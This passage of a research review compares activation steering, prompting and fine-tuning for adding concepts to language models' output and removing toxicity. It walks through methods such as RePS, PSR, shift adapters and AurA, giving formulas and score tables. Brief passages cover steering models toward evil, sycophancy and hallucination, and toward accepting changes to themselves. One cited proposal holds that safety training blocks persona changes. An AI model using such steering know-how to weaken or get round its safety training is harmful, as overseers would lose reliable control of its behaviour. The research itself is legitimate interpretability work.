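The sampling method might matter as well, because Macocco and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 60% of the probability. Suppose steering raises the probability of "carrot" at some point in a story from 0.1% to 10%. If another word has a probability of 70%, the sampler always picks that word, and steering has no visible effect. If no word has more than 10%, "carrot" can easily be among the candidates. Instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer words, so this sampling method could hide a moderate effect on them but not on base models. It can't hide a strong effect, though, since steering still worked when Xenos and colleagues always took the single most likely token.

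### Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models? (2025)* comes closest to testing the same vector on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. It uses function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being told what the task is. The vectors came from instruction-tuned models given a written instruction. In three cases, adding such a vector to the corresponding base model raised its accuracy considerably, almost to the level the vector produced in the instruction-tuned model.

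Vectors taken from the base models themselves worked less well. Instruction tuning can therefore produce a better vector without making the model less responsive to it, at least when steering is meant to make the model perform a task rather than mention a topic. If a carrot vector from a base model also steered the instruction-tuned version, the problem would be how the instruction-tuned model's own vector was extracted rather than how that model responds to steering.

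Steering also worked better on instruction-tuned models in a test of tool calls, the short commands a model can use to check the weather or send a message. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations on two or three requests for each tool, then subtracted the first tool's average from the second's. Adding 0.7 times this difference at the last token of a request switched the call from the first tool to the second in 56% to 78% of cases, across eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion weights. Without steering, the models chose the second tool at most 1% of the time.

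Steering generally worked better on the instruction-tuned models than on their base versions, though the advantage was smallest at 27 billion parameters. Macocco and colleagues found the reverse, but their task was very different. Here the input already lists every tool, so the vector only has to change which plausible option the model chooses. In their task, it had to introduce a concept, such as carrots, that the prompt "Tell a story" doesn't suggest. Some of the base models were also poor at writing tool calls, which limited what steering could achieve with them.

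Instruction tuning also consists of several stages, which may have different effects. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *AntiPaSTO (2026)*, which introduces a method for steering honesty, follows the OLMo-3 models through these stages. Its measure of steerability was 0 for the base model and then took two paths:

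| Stage | Instruct branch | Reasoning branch |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 6.4 |

The Instruct branch includes explicit safety training. *AntiPaSTO* proposes that such training teaches a model to detect and block attempts to change its persona. DPO lowered steerability in both branches, which fits the earlier suggestion that training on human preferences makes a model more reluctant to mention something out of place. But in the function-vector experiments, which used the older OLMo-2 models, DPO made the vectors more effective. Neither result provides much evidence about injecting topics, and it would be premature to attribute the findings of Macocco and colleagues to any one training stage.

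### The effect of model size

Across the three sizes of Qwen3, steering became less effective at adding concepts as the models grew, and prompting became more effective. Fluency and adherence to the request also improved with size, especially in the base models. Macocco and colleagues suggest that larger models may have stronger biases that are harder to change.

Fine-tuning worked better as model size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, but got worse at 14 billion. One possible reason is that the same settings don't suit every size. The published test of learning rates used SmolLM3-3B, and a rate that works at 3 billion weights may work poorly at 14 billion.

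A fixed strength might also explain the decline in steering. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering (2025)* tests CAA at many strengths on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The effect of steering followed a similar curve in both models and reached the same peak, but the larger model needed more strength to get there, and its text suffered less at high strengths. Testing both models at one moderate strength would therefore make the larger one seem harder to steer than it is.

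In the tool-calling experiments, steering worked better on larger models. The success rate on Qwen3 rose from 45% at 0.6 billion weights to 69% at 1.7 billion, 77% at 8 billion and 78% at 14 billion. It probably levels off because the intervention can only change the first token of a tool's name and four of the names begin with "get", so at most 165 of the 210 switches, or 79%, were possible. The trend was less regular on real software tools. For a set of retail tools, the rate rose from 23% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 8 billion, then fell to 37% at 14 billion.

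These experiments added the vector at the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into next-token probabilities. No later layer can weaken or redirect the change, however large the model is. Macocco and colleagues changed activations throughout the network and needed the effect to last for up to 100 tokens, which gives a larger model many more chances to return to what it would have written without steering.

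## Better steering vectors and how close they come to prompting

Most of the steering vectors in these comparisons were simple ones, either averages of activations or SAE features chosen by their labels. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues called steering "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning, but added that it had not reached its full potential. Researchers have since tried to close the gap by choosing SAE features more carefully, changing the training loss, copying a prompt's effect on the activations, and training a vector for every layer. The best results on *AXBENCH* are now slightly above prompting, although part of the gain came from changes that also made the output less relevant to the request.

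### Choosing SAE features that affect the output

An SAE feature may activate on text about a concept but do little to make the model write about it. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed an "output score" that rates a feature by its effect on what the model writes, rather than by the texts that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen combined this score with human-written labels.

The labels are tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users mark their own posts with topics. For each post, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then compared these predictions with the real tags using a modified F1 score:

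$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature catches, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it wrongly flags. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set the constant $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so a false positive counts ten times as much as a miss. This favours a high threshold, so a feature has to be active through much of a post about baseball, and a passing mention isn't enough.

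They ignored rare tags, dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, the scores for several forums were close to LoRA's in *AXBENCH*. That is a large improvement for SAEs, but LoRA did poorly on this model, averaging about 0.59 out of 2 while prompting averaged 1.07. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags.

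The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AXBENCH* and didn't train LoRA on the new tags. Prompting improved when they switched to these plainer tags, so LoRA might have improved too. They also tested only feature–tag pairs that already matched well, while *AXBENCH* used 500 concepts whether or not the SAE had a good feature for them. Someone who wants a model to write about carrots can use this method only if the SAE has a good carrot feature.

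Better tuning is a less likely explanation, because *AXBENCH*, by its own account, also chose a separate strength for each concept.

Easier labels can't explain all of the improvement either, because Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than randomly chosen ones when tested with the original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score lowered the results only modestly, so most of the benefit came from choosing features that detect a topic well.

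Jørgensen and Hansen searched across all features and tags and kept only the closest matches, so they chose the concepts as well as the features. *AXBENCH* started from a fixed concept and took whichever feature detected it best. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction with *AXBENCH*, where choosing features by detection didn't improve steering at all.

The selected features came close to prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from relevance and fluency. A well-chosen feature can get baseball into the text, for example, but the result is still a worse answer than a prompted one.

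### Training on pairs of answers

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues trained vectors with a new loss, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Like preference training for chat models, RePS compares two answers to the same request, here one with the concept and one without.

*AXBENCH* has no such pairs, because its examples with and without the concept answer different requests. For each of the 72 requests with a concept example, Wu and colleagues therefore generated an ordinary answer too. If $y_c$ is the answer with the concept and $y$ the ordinary one, the main part of the loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta^+)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

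$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y_c|}\log p_v(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x)$$

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability with the vector added, $p$ is the probability without it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The loss falls when steering makes the concept answer more probable or the ordinary one less probable. The weight $\beta^+$ is larger for concept answers that are very unlikely without steering.

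Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −40 and an answer about carrots −100. Then $\beta^+ = 60$. Raising the carrot answer's average log-probability per token by 0.1 adds 6 to $\Delta^+$, while lowering the ordinary answer's average by the same amount adds only 0.1. For a concept this unlikely, the formula mostly rewards making the answer that mentions the concept more probable, much as the fine-tuning loss does. The ordinary answer matters more when the unsteered model is already fairly likely to mention the concept, because $\beta^+$ is then close to 1.

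An earlier preference loss, BiPO, measures how much steering changes each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues suspected that this comparison keeps the steered model too close to its usual behaviour, so they left it out of their own loss, RePS. A second term in RePS trains the same vector to remove the concept, by projecting out the vector's direction and favouring the ordinary answer.

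RePS also picks a random steering strength at each training step. This fixes a likely weakness of the supervised steering vector in *AXBENCH*, which was trained at one strength and then used at others.

*Steer Like the LLM* lists the RePS scores beside the original ones for layer 20 of both Gemma models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (single vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
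| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS, LoRA | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| RePS, LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

A single RePS vector closes about 44% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting on the smaller model and 59% on the larger one. Some of this improvement could come from the random strengths or the new data instead of the loss. To check, Wu and colleagues also used random strengths with the ordinary text-prediction loss. They report that RePS still did better with all three kinds of intervention, on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion weights.

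LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting on the smaller model but do much worse than prompting on the larger one. On the larger model, they also do worse than the single steering vector, although they change four layers and can vary their changes with the input. Overfitting to the 72 training pairs is one possible reason, but it would have to affect the larger model much more to explain these results.

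### Broad concepts and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, by a separate research group, tests RePS on a benchmark with concepts at three levels of detail. From broadest to most specific, these might be enthusiasm, celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray". The table shows overall scores for Gemma-2-9B on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the benchmark's three domains (language features, personality and sentiment).

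| Method | Broad intent | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

DiffMean, RePS and prompting work equally well for broad concepts, and DiffMean needs no training. For exact wording, DiffMean does no better than not steering the model. RePS does much better, but it still scores far below prompting and averages only about 1.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

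This may help explain DiffMean's poor results in *AXBENCH*, where many labels describe particular words. Averaging activations over many texts probably captures a general mood or subject better than a specific word, which affects only a few tokens. If so, *AXBENCH* overstates the benefit of training a vector when the aim is just to make a model sound more enthusiastic.

### Generating vectors from a description

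RePS needs new examples and new training for every concept. HyperSteer instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the intervention from a description of the concept. On the same two sets of *AXBENCH* concepts, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on the smaller model and 1.091 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

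The hypernetwork also receives the user's request, so it can produce one intervention for a question about natural selection and another for a recipe, whereas a fixed carrot vector is the same for both. However, the hypernetwork has to run alongside the language model, and its interventions are harder to interpret than a single direction with a known meaning.

### Copying what a prompt does to the activations

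*Steer Like the LLM* starts from prompting, the method that steering is meant to match. The model writes an answer under a prompt that asks for a trait such as sycophancy. The researchers then feed this answer back to the model twice, once after the full prompt and once after the same request without the trait instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the instruction's effect on each token of the answer.

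In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was strong on some tokens and almost zero on others. It tended to be larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic. Ordinary steering reproduces this pattern poorly because it adds the same vector at every token.

The method that came out of this, prompt steering replacement (PSR), lets the strength depend on the activation:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \,\max(0,\; h_i \cdot w + b)\; z$$

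Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ form a small detector that decides how much of $z$ to add to each token. If the detector outputs 2 for a token at the end of one sentence and 0 for a token in the middle of the next, the first token gets $2\alpha z$ and the second gets nothing. ReFT-r1 also trains with a detector, but adds the same amount to every token.

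Training can make the example answers more probable, as in fine-tuning. Alternatively, it can minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those under the prompt, at the steered layer and all later ones. The researchers tried both kinds of training, with constant and token-specific strengths, at one layer and at every layer:

| Layers | Training | Strength | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
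|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Text prediction | Constant | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One | Text prediction | Token-specific | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One | Imitating the prompt | Constant | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One | Imitating the prompt | Token-specific | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Every | Text prediction | Constant | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Every | Text prediction | Token-specific | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Every | Imitating the prompt | Constant | 0.783 | 1.053 |
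| Every | Imitating the prompt | Token-specific | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last version scores higher on both models than prompting (0.731 and 1.075) and much higher than the original LoRA (0.641 and 0.602). But token-specific strengths contribute the least to the improvement. Averaged over the matching pairs in the table, they add about 0.04, while steering at every layer instead of one adds about 0.25. Imitating the prompt adds between 0.23 and 0.30 on the larger model and has mixed effects on the smaller one.

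Steering with a constant strength may work so well because the model partly corrects for it. In the layer where the researchers added a single constant vector, the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no steering, but a few layers later they were closer. The later layers apparently move some of the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have put it.

A larger model can evidently make good use of fixed vectors if they are trained in the right way. Moving to the larger model raised the score of constant vectors at every layer from 0.783 to 1.053 when they were trained to imitate a prompt, but left it about the same when they were trained on text prediction. This counts against one explanation of why prompting gains so much from a larger model. On that explanation, a more capable model can do little more with a fixed vector because the vector contains no information about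 where a concept fits.

### The cost in relevance

The separate ratings show how the best version of PSR overtakes prompting. (The prompting scores here come from a new run, which is why they differ slightly from the original 0.731 and 1.075.)

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
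| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

On the smaller model, PSR scores 0.35 points higher than prompting on the concept and 0.33 lower on relevance. Its overall score is still higher, because an answer without the concept scores 0 however relevant it is, and leaving out the concept was prompting's most common failure. Prompting is still the better choice for someone who prefers a relevant answer without the concept to an off-topic answer with it. The tradeoff is better on the larger model, where PSR gains 0.15 on the concept and loses 0.12 on relevance.

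PSR also did well at adding personality traits. The researchers tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination on three chat models, adjusting the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as prompted text. PSR with imitation at every layer averaged 92.5 out of 100 across the three traits on Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4 on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting averaged 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 on the same models, and DiffMean at one layer averaged between 29 and 35.

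PSR did less well on precise instructions about format or language. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best version of PSR, although the two methods were much closer on three smaller models. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a vector for "sections" can't specify that number. For several other instructions, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that one direction per layer is too simple to copy every prompt.

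PSR also needs examples of successful prompting, because it learns to copy them. It can turn a working prompt into vectors that work without the prompt, but it is less obviously useful for a concept that no prompt can produce.

### One trained vector per layer compared with LoRA

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, approached the same question from fine-tuning. They wanted to know how much of what LoRA does depends on the input. If $z$ is the vector that enters a weight matrix and $\mu$ is its average over many inputs, the output that LoRA adds splits into two parts:

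$$\Delta W z = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (z - \mu)$$

The part $\Delta W \mu$ is the same for every input. Gröger and colleagues trained 18 models with LoRA on 26 benchmarks, then replaced LoRA's output with this constant part. The models kept about 85% of their gains from training.

This suggested training the constant part directly. Their "shift adapter" learns one vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ and adds it at every token:

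$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + b_\ell$$

The shift adapter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is a form of activation steering, even though Gröger and colleagues present it as an alternative to fine-tuning. It has the same form as the constant vectors at every layer in *Steer Like the LLM*. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA at rank 8.

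On 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, the shift adapter had an average accuracy of 0.746 and rank-8 LoRA 0.745, up from 0.620 without training. Gröger and colleagues then compared the two methods on 500 *AXBENCH* concepts with Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift adapter | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.867 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 0.914 |
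| DiffMean, every layer | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 0.207 |
| DiffMean, layer 20 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 0.180 |

LoRA's lead of 0.047 is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072). Most of the lead comes from relevance. LoRA's ability to respond to the input may therefore help it fit the concept into the answer, but it has almost no effect on whether the concept appears.

Applying DiffMean at every layer improves it very little and makes the output much less fluent. So the benefit of steering at every layer seems to depend on training the vectors together. If each layer adds a separately computed difference, the changes accumulate from layer to layer, and the method doesn't check their combined effect.

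Training also sets the strength of a shift adapter, so the strength needs no separate search, although Gröger and colleagues had to search for a learning rate. The range of strengths that work is fairly narrow. In tests on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, the vectors kept at least 90% of their effect only when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length.

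A constant shift can't replace LoRA for every task. Gröger and colleagues trained models to sort lists of invented words by vowel count, which the models' activations didn't already represent. LoRA learned a little, while the shift adapter stayed near chance. This limit should seldom matter for concept injection, because the model has usually already learned the concept being injected, such as carrots.

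### Why the shift adapter's score doesn't show that it beats prompting

The shift adapter's 0.867 and prompting's 0.731 on the same model aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tests. Gröger and colleagues generated 64 tokens per answer rather than 128, and used two requests specific to each concept instead of *AXBENCH*'s ten fixed ones. They also didn't test prompting.

LoRA's scores suggest how much such differences matter. On the same model and the same kind of concepts, LoRA scored 0.641 in *AXBENCH* and 0.914 here. Part of the gap must come from training, since Gröger and colleagues adapted every layer and tuned the learning rate for the steering score. The rest could come from the requests or the shorter answers, but there is no way to tell how large each part is.

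DiffMean at layer 20 scored 0.180 in one test and 0.178 in the other. An unsteered model scores about 0.15 on similar concepts, so DiffMean has hardly any effect in either test. A method that barely works will get similar scores in both tests even if one is much easier for methods that do work, so these scores don't show that the tests are equally hard.

The closest match under *AXBENCH*'s own conditions is the version in *Steer Like the LLM* that uses constant vectors at every layer and trains them on text prediction. It scored 0.792 on this model, slightly above prompting. On the larger model it scored 0.757, far below prompting's 1.075. Gröger and colleagues didn't run their *AXBENCH* test on a model of that size.

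The table lists the main scores. Those marked "yes" all use *AXBENCH*'s concepts for layer 20 and its standard evaluation, but different teams ran and tuned the methods, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Comparable with *AXBENCH* prompting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | – |
| LoRA, original | 0.641 | 0.602 | Yes |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | Yes |
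| RePS, LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 | Yes |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | Yes |
| Constant vectors at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 | Yes |
| PSR at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 | Yes |
| SAE features with Stack Exchange tags | – | Close to original LoRA | No: selected concepts with plainer labels |
| Shift adapter | 0.867 | – | No: different requests and shorter answers |
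| Rank-8 LoRA, tested with the shift adapter | 0.914 | – | No: comparable only with the shift adapter |
| RePS in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | – | 2.56 out of 4 | No: different concepts and scale (prompting scored 3.10) |

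## Removing toxicity: where steering came out ahead

Macocco and colleagues found that all three steering methods they tested kept toxicity out of a model's output better than prompting and fine-tuning did, often by a significant margin. When the task was to add concepts, steering had scored below both. In earlier work on toxicity, steering also did better than simple prompts. But Macocco and colleagues measured only whether the output was toxic, not whether it stayed readable.

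### The removal experiment

The models and steering methods (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT) were the same as in the injection experiment. For training, the steering methods used 356 toxic and 379 clean texts from RealToxicityPrompts, and fine-tuning used 455 toxic openings with clean continuations from the same collection.

For prompting, Macocco and colleagues put an instruction before each test input, chosen at random from those in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024). Macocco and colleagues count ten instructions, but their appendix lists eleven. The test inputs came from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a collection of prompts built to provoke toxic text.

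Steering had a smaller effect on instruction-tuned models than on base models, but it usually reduced their toxicity at least mildly. It was less effective at adding concepts to the same models. For both tasks, steering became less effective as the Qwen3 models got larger. Most of the scores appear only in charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. Instruction-tuned models may produce less toxic text to begin with, which would leave less for any method to remove.

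### No measure of quality

The judge's instructions were to rate only toxicity and ignore completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with the context. An empty reply, a harmless phrase repeated twenty times or an unrelated sentence could therefore get full marks. The judge agreed closely with human raters, but they used the same rubric, so their ratings ignored these qualities too.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives an example of a judge crediting broken text with the intended behaviour. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards accepting changes to itself and asked whether it would mind adopting the style of a particular book. At a high steering strength, the answer degenerated. The judge gave it 0 out of 2 for fluency but still +3 for the behaviour, on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers therefore filter their results by fluency.

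Macocco and colleagues publish no fluency scores for removal. The fluency scores in their charts are averages over concepts such as carrots and vehicles, so they come from the injection experiment. The type-token ratio and the other quality measures that need little compute come from that experiment too, because the toxic prompts used to test removal already made the text somewhat monotonous and unnatural. The judge's safety training also often kept it from rating how well the output followed the instruction.

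This gap matters because steering made base models repetitive when it added concepts. If it did the same here, the repetition wouldn't lower the removal score and could even raise it, since a model that keeps repeating a harmless phrase produces no toxic text.

### AurA compared with prompting

Suau and colleagues had already compared prompting with an activation-based method called AurA (AUROC adaptation). AurA weakens the neurons that respond to toxic text. For each neuron outside the attention layers, it measures how well the neuron's strongest response to a sentence separates 500 toxic comments from 2,000 non-toxic ones. If this AUROC is above 0.5, AurA multiplies the neuron's output by

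$$\alpha = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its output, and one with an AUROC of 1 keeps none. Users don't have to choose a steering strength, and they can build the change into the model's weights.

The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. AurA lowered it from 0.382 to 0.180 in Falcon-7B and from 0.380 to 0.173 in Mistral-7B. The effect was smaller in GPT-2-XL, where the score fell from 0.382 to 0.289. The score understates the change in how often a single continuation is toxic. For example, if the chance that a continuation is toxic halves from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 falls only from 72% to 47%.

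Suau and colleagues tested the prompts on Falcon-7B-instruct, with and without AurA. The table shows eight of the eleven detoxifying instructions in shortened form, followed by one that contradicts itself.

| Instruction | Prompt alone | Prompt and AurA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| Be positive and always nice, and use no negative words | 0.233 | 0.160 |
| Be thoughtful, respectful and cordial | 0.259 | 0.149 |
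| Write like a peaceful person such as Gandhi | 0.261 | 0.131 |
| Refrain from saying anything harmful | 0.293 | 0.185 |
| Be harmless and ethical, and avoid toxic, racist or sexist language | 0.306 | 0.174 |
| Show no trace of misogyny or gender bias | 0.354 | 0.199 |
| Include no harmful, racist, sexist, toxic or illegal content | 0.389 | 0.202 |
| Be polite and helpful, and show no toxicity, racism or sexism | 0.404 | 0.173 |
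| Be nice, then be toxic and mean | 0.372 | 0.230 |

AurA alone reduced toxicity more than any of the eleven prompts did alone. On average, the prompts reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28, and combining them with AurA raised this to 2.35. A developer can therefore use both, although a poor prompt can make AurA's result slightly worse.

The prompts also vary widely in how well they work. Drawing one at random, as Macocco and colleagues did, gives an average toxicity of about 0.31 on this model, while the best prompt gives 0.233. Their prompting score therefore represents a typical simple instruction, and testing several and keeping the best would probably do better. They acknowledge that more sophisticated ways of finding prompts might help, but they didn't test any.

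### What AurA costs

AurA raised perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly, by 0.52 in Falcon-7B and 0.72 in Mistral-7B. Perplexity here measures how well the changed model predicts existing articles, not how well it writes. Suau and colleagues tested the writing more directly by asking people to compare pairs of continuations from seven models, one generated with AurA and one without. Five annotators compared each pair.

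The version with AurA was less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%, but it was also less coherent with the prompt in 32% and more coherent in 14%. The loss of coherence was largest for Llama 2, where annotators found the AurA version less coherent half the time and more coherent 7% of the time.

Some loss of coherence may be unavoidable in this task, because the annotators judged whether the opening and continuation seemed to have been written together, and a polite ending fits badly after an insult. The comparison also didn't include prompting, so it can't show whether a good instruction would have made the text civil with less loss of coherence.

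AurA also had side effects on harmless tasks. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Some of the drop was due to longer answers, such as "The Orioles come from Baltimore" instead of "Baltimore", which the scoring program marked wrong. When Suau and colleagues accepted answers that contained the original one, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9. Average scores on five knowledge and reasoning tests changed much less, by 2.4 points in Falcon-7B and hardly at all in Mistral-7B.

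### Linear AcT's toxicity results

Rodríguez and colleagues compared Linear AcT with AurA, ITI and a plain shift in the average activation. They gave each model 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, then used a classifier and an LLM judge to measure the share of continuations that were toxic. For methods with an adjustable strength, they reported results at the setting that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1.

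| Method | Gemma-2-2B: classifier / judge | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: classifier / judge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% / 13.42% | 53.1 | 5.80% / 15.00% | 65.3 |
| AurA | 2.12% / 9.04% | 53.0 | 1.90% / 8.12% | 65.5 |
| ITI | 0.74% / 5.36% | 52.6 | 1.60% / 6.53% | 64.7 |
| Average shift | 0.54% / 4.10% | 51.6 | 1.38% / 5.60% | 64.7 |
| Linear AcT | 0.56% / 4.14% | 51.3 | 1.35% / 6.68% | 64.5 |

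Linear AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama when measured by the classifier, but by only 3.2 and 2.2 when measured by the judge. The judge detected more toxicity throughout, so the classifier may have missed some less obvious cases.

The small drops on the MMLU knowledge test show that Linear AcT didn't severely damage the models, but MMLU doesn't measure the quality of the continuations. The perplexity of the generated text rose from 6.68 to 7.99 in Gemma and from 5.68 to 6.28 in Llama. This is weak evidence of damage, because polite replies to hostile openings are unexpected anyway. The comparison didn't include direct ratings of fluency, and it didn't test prompting or fine-tuning.

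### A comparison that limits perplexity

Suau and Rodríguez both worked on AurA, on Linear AcT and on the comparison by Macocco and colleagues, so evidence from other researchers is useful. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with several kinds of steering on two collections of toxic text. Its own method selects SAE features that activate together in neighbouring layers and point in similar directions, then adds the average direction of the selected features at each layer.

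The results show how much each method reduced toxicity, using only settings that kept perplexity below 1.5 times its normal value. Relative perplexity is in brackets, and a dash means no setting within this limit reduced toxicity by at least 0.02.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, RealToxicityPrompts | Gemma-2-2B, Jigsaw | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RealToxicityPrompts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
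| Prompting | 0.053 (1.27) | – | 0.110 (0.80) | 0.021 (0.53) |
| CAA, one layer | 0.022 (1.02) | – | 0.090 (0.58) | 0.034 (0.57) |
| CAA, several layers | 0.070 (0.95) | – | 0.114 (0.83) | 0.060 (0.85) |
| ITI | 0.119 (1.12) | 0.027 (1.04) | – | 0.077 (0.41) |
| LoReFT | – | – | – | 0.035 (1.32) |
| CircuitSteer | 0.113 (1.32) | 0.072 (0.93) | 0.128 (0.51) | 0.034 (0.60) |

These results partly support Macocco and colleagues. On RealToxicityPrompts, ITI reduced toxicity more than twice as much as prompting on Gemma-2-2B, a base model. On the instruction-tuned Llama, prompting did about as well as CAA at several layers, and ITI had no acceptable setting. On Jigsaw, CAA and ITI both reduced Llama's toxicity more than prompting did, and ITI reduced it the most of any method. The best steering method in each test beat prompting, but only CircuitSteer did so in all four. Each test used only 100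 prompts, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

The limit on perplexity is also a poor safeguard against repetition, because repetitive text has low perplexity. Saadatinia and colleagues accepted relative perplexities as low as 0.01 and treated lower values as better. With CircuitSteer, Llama's output on RealToxicityPrompts had about half its normal perplexity, which could result from either plain, polite prose or a repeated phrase.

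### Does a provocation override an instruction?

The rest of the input can weaken an instruction's effect. If a prompt contains an instruction to be kind followed by an insult, the model has evidence for both a kind continuation and a hostile one. Steering changes the activations at each step whatever the input contains, so a provocation might weaken steering less than it weakens an instruction.

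Suau and colleagues found that a later instruction can cancel an earlier one. Asking Falcon-7B-instruct to be nice lowered toxicity from 0.385 to 0.233, but following that request with one to be toxic raised it back to 0.372. With AurA, the same contradictory input gave 0.230, still well below the level without any instruction.

But provocative prompts weaken activation-based methods too. In Falcon-7B, AurA reduced the toxicity score by a factor of 3.3 on mild openings but only 1.4 on toxic ones. Part of this difference arises because the score is based on 25 continuations, so it changes little when toxic text is very likely. When an instruction asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", AurA lowered the score only from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that their toxic examples may not have covered unethical or foolish text.

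The competition explanation is therefore plausible, but no experiment here compares prompting with steering while varying only how provocative the input is.

### Does naming toxicity evoke it?

Putting the word "carrot" in a prompt makes carrots more likely to appear in the output, even if the rest of the sentence has no effect on the model. For the same reason, using the word "racist" or "toxic" in a prompt meant to prevent such output could make it more likely. This would particularly affect base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and may continue a text about racism with more text about racism.

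Suau and colleagues' prompting results fit this idea. The model's output had an average toxicity of 0.363 with the four prompts that name specific harms, such as racism or misogyny, and 0.277 with the other seven. Two of those four prompts left the model slightly more toxic than it was without any instruction.

These prompts also differ in length, tone and what they ask for, so this isn't a controlled test. The most successful prompt combines a prohibition, "Do not use negative words", with a request to be nice. A better test would state the same request once as something to do and once as something to avoid. It would also need base models, since Falcon-7B-instruct had already been trained to follow instructions.

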